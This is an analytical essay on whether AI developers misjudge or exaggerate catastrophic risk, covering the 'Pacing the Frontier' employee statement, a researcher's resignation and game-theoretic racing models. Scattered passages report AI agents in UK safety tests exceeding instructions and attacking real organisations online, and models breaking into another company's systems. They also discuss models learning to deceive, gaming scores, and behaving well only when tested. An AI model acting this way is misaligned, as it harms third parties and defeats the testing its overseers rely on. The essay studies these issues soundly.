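The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. When the blogger Simon Willison wrote about the statement on 2 August, there were 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the one conspicuous absence was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

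OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the company, which makes the signature weaker evidence of private conviction than if management had disapproved. Still, 267 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so perhaps signing did not feel safe to everyone.

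Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. It was 9.8% at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219). The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the 199 include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. But the headcounts presumably include many people in sales and administration, so the share among researchers may be higher.

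About nine in ten of Anthropic's employees had not signed the statement a day after its release. The petition doesn't show why, so they can't be assumed to be unworried. Some may have distrusted the US government or thought the danger small, and others may have found the wording too timid. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, called it "softpedaling", and an employee who agreed with him might have refused to sign for that reason.

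It is also weak evidence of how high the signatories' own estimates are. Mowshowitz praises the drafters for wording that people could accept without taking a particular view of the risks, and signatories' comments vary a lot. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, calls it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people when nobody knows how to control them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google fears that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be planned. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a similar reason, saying that changing pace may prove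 necessary, will be hard and needs preparation.

All the signatories endorsed the claim about competition. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, went further and wrote that AI companies seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks", even though most of the industry's leaders see an uncomfortably high chance of disaster. His explanation is almost exactly the one this section examines, and he works in the industry, but one engineer at a very large company may not know what its leaders think.

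### Jacob Coxon's two diagnoses

Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that the people building it "earnestly believe" this. He had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

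He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up that money is decent evidence that he meant what he said.

Coxon's testimony supports the charge of avoidance at OpenAI and the competitive explanation at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is close to what Suleyman and Krueger say about AI researchers in general. He thought staff at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly.

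He had been at Anthropic for only four months, a short time in which to learn what several thousand people think. His description of OpenAI doesn't fit everyone there either. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published an essay two days before the resignation that described racing at all costs as "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The day after the resignation, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better ways of aligning it, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports. Neither fact shows what an ordinary engineer at OpenAI thinks. But on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's essay appeared, the company began training a model much more powerful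 than its best public one, so alarm among its leaders was evidently compatible with continuing the work.

Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose words for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, say that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. If Coxon is right, public statements understate what executives believe, the opposite of what we would expect if they were exaggerating the danger to impress investors. It would also explain the composure that Yudkowsky and Soares found suspicious. But Coxon names nobody, so the claim is hard to check.

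Several colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from existing models "low", as PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes. Many serious researchers give much lower figures, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, so Hubinger's estimate is weak evidence about the danger, but it is very good evidence about what a senior developer believes.

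Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collects more of these replies. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely extinction was, but found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". These replies are a poor sample of AI staff's views because they come from people who chose to answer a viral post about extinction.

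Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, made a more useful claim, which a survey could test. He said that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the earlier example of who joins an AI company, the least worried employees decided when to release a model. If Marks is right, the people with the most authority are instead the most worried, and the composition of the staff can't explain why the companies go ahead. Marks thinks they do so because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

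### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic had already said something similar as a company, in a post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark on 4 June 2026. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes the post. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready for it.

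They favoured being able to pause, but only if several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. In a passage quoted by *What's Happening Now*, they conceded that a single company could stop at once, but said this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front. According to the text on Slashdot, Anthropic also said that if there were systems for checking that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier did so too.

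This offer is hard to assess because nobody has met its conditions, so Anthropic has not yet had to act on it, and because "we expect" is not a promise. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Nolan thinks a joint pause is unlikely when several of the companies are preparing to go public, and notes that Anthropic had filed to do so only the week before. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted safety rules to hold back its rivals. Anthropic denies this.

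In February, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge not to train models without adequate safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. A critic could say that Anthropic replaced a promise it could have kept with one it will probably never have to act on. A defender could say that the old promise would have handed the lead to somebody worse. Both descriptions fit the facts, and which is fairer depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped.

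### How a worried company can decide to go ahead

The earlier example of two companies treated all the danger as coming from one firm's release. In a race, a company that holds back removes only part of the danger, since its rivals may cause the catastrophe anyway. A company in this position goes ahead if

*B* > *d* × *s* × *L*

where *B* is what the company gains by going ahead, *d* is the amount by which its own choice raises the probability of catastrophe, *s* is the share of the loss that it counts, and *L* is the whole loss.

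Suppose that the company's gain is *B* = 1 and that the loss from a catastrophe would be a thousand times as large, *L* = 1,000. Suppose too that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the company goes ahead and 9.5% if it doesn't, so *d* = 0.005. If the company counts only a hundredth of the loss, the added expected loss it considers is 0.005 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.05, a twentieth of its gain, and it proceeds. If it counted the entire loss, that figure would be 5 and it would stop. The managers' belief about the risk is the same in both cases. They would stop once they counted more than a fifth of the loss, because at a fifth the added expected loss equals the gain (0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 1).

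A manager can therefore sincerely tell a reporter that there is a 10% chance of disaster and still continue the work. The 10% is the risk from everyone's activity combined, while the company's decision depends on the half a percentage point that it adds.

Extinction is a special case because it would kill the managers too, and even a completely selfish manager might object to an extra 1 in 200 chance of dying. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that many colleagues would do the same. But one employee's departure changes the odds by far less than 1%, so Thomas may be sincere and still be unable to make that trade by leaving. Coxon tried to answer this reasoning in his resignation thread, where he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". If enough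 of them left together, *d* would no longer be negligible.

The value of *d* can also be negative. Managers may believe that if they stopped, a more careless company would take their place and put the world in greater danger. Going ahead then looks right even to someone who counts the entire loss. This unselfish reasoning is roughly the theory that Coxon attributes to Anthropic. It could be correct for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but it can't be correct for every company, and people tend to think well of their own employer. Suppose the managers put *d* at −0.002 when it is really 0.005. They think they are reducing the expected loss by 2 when they are actually increasing it by 5.

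So the optimism that Suleyman complains of could persist in a company whose staff all give frightening estimates of the overall risk, because they could still underestimate how much their own work adds to it. Interviewers often ask executives for the chance of catastrophe, but they seldom ask how much that chance would fall if the executive's company closed.

### What changes when everyone slows down

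Suppose five such companies are racing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if they all continue, 9.5% if one stops, 8% if four slow down while one races on, and 2% if all five slow down. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because most of the danger remains as long as any company is still racing. The world gains 5 (0.005 × 1,000) if one company stops and 80 if all five slow down, which is sixteen times the benefit from only five times as many companies.

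Each company would also lose less in a joint slowdown than by stopping alone, say 0.3 instead of 1, because it would lose no customers to the others. A company that cheats by racing on while the other four slow down avoids that loss and gains 1 by taking their customers. The table compares each outcome for one company with the outcome if everybody races.

| Share of the loss the company counts | It stops alone | All five slow down | It cheats while the others slow down |
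|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.95 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| 10% | −0.5 | +7.7 | +3 |
| 100% | +4 | +79.7 | +21 |

For example, a company that counts 1% of the loss values the reduction in risk from a joint slowdown at 0.08 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.8. It gives up 0.3 by slowing down, so its net gain is 0.5.

That company would prefer a joint slowdown to the race, but it would do better still by cheating. If all five reason this way, they all race, and each ends up worse off than if all had held back. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, a treaty would need inspectors and penalties.

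A company that counts 10% of the loss, by contrast, would lose by stopping alone but would not want to cheat once the others slowed down. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to think they are in this situation. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that people in China, the US and the companies will be able to coordinate once they realise that everyone else wants to slow down too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. With its offer in June, Anthropic in effect claimed that it, too, would rather keep such an agreement than cheat.

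In the bottom row, the company stops regardless of what the others do. No frontier developer has stopped for good. Going by these numbers, either none of them counts the whole loss, or their managers think stopping alone would lower the risk by less than half a percentage point.

Trust would be hard to establish. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Geoff Penington of OpenAI warned that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, thought coordination among American companies was feasible and worried much more about an arms race with China. xAI's absence from the petition matters because, in the example, a single company outside the agreement keeps the risk at 8%.

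### A real constraint or a convenient belief

The claim that "if we stop, others will not" may be true, but it is very convenient for a company to believe, because it makes a profitable decision look unavoidable. It is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company cites its rivals as its reason for racing and, by racing, gives them the same reason. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, worried in his comment on the petition that his own company was contributing to the race.

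According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that AI developers are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anything can. He thinks they are wrong, because governments could restrict access to the huge numbers of chips that the race depends on. He also mentioned other motives, including "the desire to make tons of money". Developers with that motive might find it convenient to believe that the race can't be stopped.

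Coxon takes competitive pressure seriously but has doubts as well. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its rivals, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later.

One way to tell whether competition is a real constraint or a rationalisation is to look at how companies respond to rules that bind everyone. A company that races only because of its rivals should welcome such a rule, even if it costs the company money. The evidence on this is mixed. Pachocki has said that he favours binding rules to slow the pace, along with voluntary steps, according to Nolan. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and a critic of the industry, points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory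 outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Competition with other American companies is a poor excuse for this, because an audit law would normally apply to them too. OpenAI might have better objections, such as bad drafting or the burden of many different state laws. Even so, its lobbying is probably a better guide to what it wants than an essay in favour of regulation, because lobbying costs more.

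Another test of this view is whether companies neglect quick precautions. Competition can explain why a company skips a safety measure that would delay a model by six months, but not why it skips one that takes hardly any time. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment even from a selfish point of view, because customers would buy more from a developer whose systems they could rely on. If he is right, something other than competition is keeping them from investing more, and it may well be the kind of optimism that Suleyman describes. The companies would presumably dispute this.

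If a company hurries because it fears being overtaken, it should slow down when its nearest rival is a year behind and speed up again as the gap closes. If it works at full speed regardless of its lead, it has some other reason for hurrying. Outsiders would struggle to apply this test because companies keep their best models secret, so nobody outside can measure the gap.

A company may also be able to slow down alone, at least briefly. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training, and Anthropic also took steps to pause training over incidents of its own. Both companies survived, but these interruptions were short, and a company that can survive a pause of a few weeks may not survive one of a year. Still, they suggest that competition limits how long a company can slow down rather than preventing it from slowing down at all, and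 a company could investigate that limit if it wanted to.

A developer's willingness to find out whether its competitors would also stop is evidence that it wants to stop, because a developer using them as an excuse would avoid asking. On this point, Anthropic's conduct looks better than its critics allow, because it has said that it will research the systems needed to verify a slowdown. Schulman wants the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. It would be useful to know how much money and staff they devote to this.

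The US government has so far given the companies little help. On the day Coxon resigned, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". His refusal makes the constraint on the companies more real, since they can't impose an international agreement alone. It also makes *Pacing the Frontier* easier to support, because an executive can ask for the means to slow down without expecting to have to use them soon.

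## The view that developers judge the risks fairly or exaggerate them

Suleyman, Bengio and Coxon disagree about why developers keep building advanced AI, but all three think it is very dangerous. If they are wrong about the danger, an engineer who isn't worried may have judged the risk well, and an executive who talks about extinction may be exaggerating it.

### Electricity as the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, made a detailed case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but they think its effects will take decades, because after someone invents a better AI method, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they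 work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners redesigned their buildings. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption gives people time to find faults, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it will be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They also think people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Operators can audit a system, monitor it, give it access only to what it needs and fit it with automatic cut-offs. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal, but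 its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it a more important job.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled that out. But measuring the asteroid didn't make an impact more likely, whereas some facts about superintelligence may be discoverable only by building it.

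A developer whose risk estimate is low because they accept this argument is not showing pessimism aversion. But the argument is a poor reason for complacency. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause serious problems of a familiar kind, including job losses, inequality and mass surveillance, and they say that companies in many industries have competed by cutting corners on safety until governments stopped them. They also don't work for a frontier developer, so people who do may be reassured by different reasons.

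### How well the case for calm has aged

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures combine very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. All these numbers are now old, and they depend heavily on what the surveys counted as use.

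The forecasters have a better argument that doesn't depend on doctors. The users who matter most to their scenario are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their newest models to build the next ones. They wouldn't face a delay like the forty years it took to rearrange factories. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

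Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it. Since then Anthropic has reported that Claude writes most of the company's code, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a statement that AI research may soon be automated.

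Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, is not persuaded by Anthropic's figures. He writes that handing tasks to an AI is different from having it build its own successor, and that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart is still at 0%. People remain responsible for the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay reporting, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But Narayanan also writes that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could break human control, and that regulators should target it. He and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are therefore worried about the same development, and differ mainly over how near it is.

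### Fixing faults as they appear

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Rohin Shah is an insider who heads the work on safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In 2019 he was one of four researchers who told the research group AI Impacts why they were fairly optimistic. Shah estimated about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from specialists in such risks. He expected problems to show up early and researchers to fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers.

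Shah still holds a similar view. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that every argument he has seen for catastrophe as the likely outcome has "pretty significant holes", although the arguments do make it plausible. For example, he agrees with the many people who worry that developers could easily train AI systems to deceive them by accident. But developers train a system on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month, so he expects it to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. A plan to take over the world needs a much longer horizon. He says the habit of deception might spread to long-term goals, but that one shouldn't predict this by default.

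Tests may miss a dangerous system that hides its faults until it is strong enough to win. Suppose one new system in ten has a dangerous fault. If tests catch 90% of these faults and never fail a sound system, a system that passes has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the faulty systems recognise the tests and behave well, the tests catch nothing, and the chance is still 10%. Shah acknowledges the problem and hopes that researchers can work on its causes in advance, such as the difficulty of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him.

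Results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes on his blog, bear on both Shah's case and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent went beyond its instructions and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Shah could reasonably say that this is the kind of early warning he expected, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that an agent with hacking tools should never have had open access to the internet. Still, professional AI testers failed to contain the agents in about 8% of the runs, which makes control look harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

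Shah recorded the interview in December 2025, according to Wiblin, his interviewer. Less than eight months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two positions are consistent, since someone who expects engineers to fix faults as they appear may well want a way to give them more time.

Shah is an optimist only by the standards of his field. His 2019 estimate left roughly a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, about the same as the low end of Dario Amodei's range, though the two estimates were not for quite the same event. If 10% is about right, developers can judge the risk fairly and still be doing something extremely dangerous.

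### Extinction as a selling point

People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger mostly point to who gains from the warnings. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could sound more powerful than a technology that might end the human race. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

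Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the reason OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. Such a mission may also appeal to idealistic researchers and donors. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks people who say superintelligence is inevitable also gain authority, because they can present themselves as the only ones able to make it safe.

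Anthropic's call in June 2026 for a way to slow down AI development drew accusations of exaggeration and insincerity. An expert at Trinity College Dublin called it a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". He also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. If he is right, Anthropic risked little by making the offer. Mark Riedl, who teaches computing at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all boarding a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

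These critics make different accusations. Some say that executives don't believe their own warnings, others that the executives do believe them but the warnings also help the company. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio says the risks may be real. Seymour and Serazio are therefore making a claim about the effects of the warnings, which doesn't show that anyone has overstated the danger.

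Sincere people can exaggerate too. It must be flattering to believe that one's job will decide the fate of humanity, and someone who enjoys that belief may examine the evidence for it less carefully. This would be motivated reasoning in the opposite direction to the kind Suleyman describes. It is just as hard to prove, because few people would admit to being flattered by the belief.

Seymour argues that the danger is unreal because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it can't form a secret plan to escape its makers. But the models that attacked real organisations during the British tests did so whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense, just as a chess program can win whether or not it wants to.

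### When, and to whom, a salesman would talk about doom

The timing of warnings is weak evidence that they are advertising, because AI companies are nearly always raising money. Advertising should come when a company needs money, and Anthropic published its post days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, not long after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. But if a company passes some financial milestone every three months, and critics are suspicious of any warning it gives in the month before or after one, two thirds of its warnings will look suspicious even if it times them at random. Stronger evidence would be warnings that grew frequent before each round of funding and stopped after it, which none of these critics has shown.

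Sam Altman's statements fit poorly with the theory that alarm about AI is salesmanship. He made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. By November 2023, with ChatGPT a success, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. This could be because a new laboratory has to excite recruits while a large business has to calm its customers. But if both alarm and reassurance count as salesmanship, almost anything an executive could say would count too.

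The theory also implies that companies should talk about doom to the people who buy their products. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports are entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials encourage viewers to let AI run a book club or help a child write a fan letter. So companies seem to prefer a friendly message when they pay for it themselves. Other technology leaders with a lot to gain from AI have also played down the danger, though as good salesmen they would presumably have noticed if fear sold AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

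Fear may still influence investors and governments. Scientific American reports that sceptics suspect Anthropic wants to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while it keeps racing. Two months before the June post, Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. The decision lost the company some sales but brought it a great deal of publicity, so it is consistent with either fair judgement or exaggeration, though the British tests suggest that worries about Mythos models had some basis.

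The theory that developers' warnings are publicity has most trouble explaining people who give something up when they warn. Coxon, who denied that the warnings were a stunt, gave up his unvested Anthropic shares by resigning, and Joe Benton left the company too. An employee who says the work is dangerous and then stops doing it does not look like someone promoting the company. Critics can reply that a sincere resignation is even better publicity than an insincere press release. That may be true, but their theory would then apply whether or not the person giving the warning is honest, well informed or right.

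In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that he signed the statement because he agreed with it and that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives do so partly out of fear, because it "would be disturbing" if the signatories meant what they said. He is in effect accusing the sceptics of pessimism aversion, and he has about as much evidence as Suleyman had when he accused the people in the boardroom of it.

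Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives a simpler reason not to dismiss talk of superintelligence as charlatanism: many well-informed people take it seriously, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, and plenty of them don't sell AI.

The critics have a stronger case when they complain about what the companies leave out. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suspects that talk of extinction draws attention away from everyday harms such as copyright theft. A company has a reason to be more candid about a disaster in 2035 than about damage its product did last week, because nobody can sue over the disaster yet. It might therefore overstate distant dangers and understate present ones. Its errors could average out to near zero, but that would not help the people harmed by the present product.

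### Despair and the pull of bad news

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, think pessimism is itself harmful. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that LeCun complained of "apocalyptic cults" whose followers "just get depressed and give up" instead of looking for solutions. Chollet had heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 or 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement.

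The distress is real. Members of an online group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, described months of grief and trouble sleeping and eating. But they had joined a campaign, which suggests they hadn't given up. Chollet also mentions people who have stopped saving because they expect AI to bring abundance, so the problem may be certainty more than pessimism. LeCun himself says that a risk shouldn't be dismissed merely because it is frightening, and that fear can help people focus. He and Chollet have shown that belief in doom can make people miserable, but this doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

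Developers might exaggerate risks because of negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally good news. For example, most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy finding it. This bias would add weight to a vivid account of extinction, but not to a forecast that hospitals will slowly adopt better software. However, it probably affects the public and journalists more than it affects developers, because people tend to be hopeful about their own projects even when they are gloomy about the world.

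Warnings of technological disaster have often been wrong. In 2008, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had already examined the risk, noting among other things that cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions, and no disaster occurred. The millennium bug is a less clear case. Computers mostly kept working when the year 2000 began, but programmers had spent years repairing them, so the lack of disruption may show that the fear was excessive or that it was useful.

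No prediction of human extinction has come true, but that would be the case however great the danger was, because nobody would be left to record it. People do survive lesser disasters, and they should have acted sooner on some of the warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol.

Jones adds a list of bad predictions by technology leaders to show that they raise false alarms. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg promised that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse, and Elon Musk predicted fifteen years ago that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. These predictions are a good reason to distrust technology leaders, but all of them were predictions of success. They suggest that technology leaders expect too much of their projects, which is closer to Suleyman's complaint than to Jones's.

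### Which mistake costs more

Since nobody knows the true risk, developers will probably err one way or the other. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (June 2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström asks which error would be worse. He regards both optimism and pessimism as distortions if they go beyond the evidence. But too much optimism may lead people to press ahead with an unsafe technology, while the extra caution that comes from too much pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. However, people who hear that there is no hope may stop trying.

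A rough calculation supports the first answer, at least for cheap precautions. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and that a precaution costing 1 would halve the chance of it. The precaution is worth taking whenever

*p* × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without it. That holds if *p* is above 0.2%, a bar that even the superforecasters' 0.38% clears. If *p* is really 10%, an optimist who skips the precaution loses 49 on balance, while a pessimist who takes it when *p* is zero wastes only 1.

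The result changes if the precaution itself causes a large loss. If that loss is 100, for example because the precaution delays medical progress by years, it is worth taking only when *p* is above 20%. At 10%, a pessimist who insists on it loses 50 on average. Narayanan and Kapoor think some drastic measures could even increase the danger. For example, if governments restricted AI to a few trusted companies to contain superintelligence, they would concentrate power and leave everyone else with weaker defences against attacks. So excessive optimism is the worse error when a company is deciding whether to run another month of tests, but it may not be when a government is deciding whether to ban a technology.

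Häggström's most useful distinction is between pessimism about whether researchers can solve the alignment problem and pessimism about whether companies and countries can agree not to build a dangerous AI. He once thought Eliezer Yudkowsky should have been humbler about alignment, since a famous pioneer's despair may demoralise everyone else. A diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic changed his mind. It shows how hard alignment might be, on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme as levels in between. Nobody knows where on that scale the problem lies, and the right precautions depend on the answer, so Häggström now wants experts to give their honest judgement even if it is bleak.

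Pessimism about agreement worries him more, because the belief that rivals won't hold back is partly self-fulfilling. He thinks researchers who despair of alignment will probably keep working on it because the problem is so interesting. He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, for combining hope about alignment with despair about China and concluding that the United States should race ahead. Developers who say that nobody else would stop make a similar pair of bets. They may be too optimistic about their own technology and too pessimistic about other people, and both errors would favour going faster.

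### The executives' own numbers

Anyone who thinks developers judge the risks fairly still has to account for executives whose stated estimates are high. On the scale above, a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify giving up as much as 50 for a precaution that halved it. At 25%, the top of Amodei's range, the limit would be 125. Precautions that large would dominate a company's plans, and the critics who quote Amodei's figure don't see them.

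If Amodei's figure is fair, something other than a low estimate of the risk must explain why precautions are so modest, and competition is the obvious candidate. If he is exaggerating, modest precautions make sense, but he has misinformed the public about a very serious risk. Seymour, like Coxon, thinks people who give such figures keep building AI because they expect less scrupulous people to build it if they don't.

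Shah partly defends companies that won't bind themselves to particular precautions. A few years ago, he says, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with safety research. Now many would rather remove such writing, because it might teach a model how to evade its overseers. A company that had firmly promised to include it would be stuck with the worse policy. Shah also thinks that companies can get out of their written commitments whenever they want, so he would prefer outside evaluators who know the details and have enough access to check what a company really does. He adds that these evaluators wouldn't have the same biases as the company's employees.

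## Whether AI researchers rate the risks lower than other people do

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the general public. But most of the difference comes from how much good they expect AI to do, and they list much the same harms as everyone else. In a large survey in 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. People who give that answer are willing to consider a bad outcome, although they may still give it too little weight.

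Because most of these surveys reach academics, they are only indirect evidence about the staff of frontier developers.

### The good that AI might do

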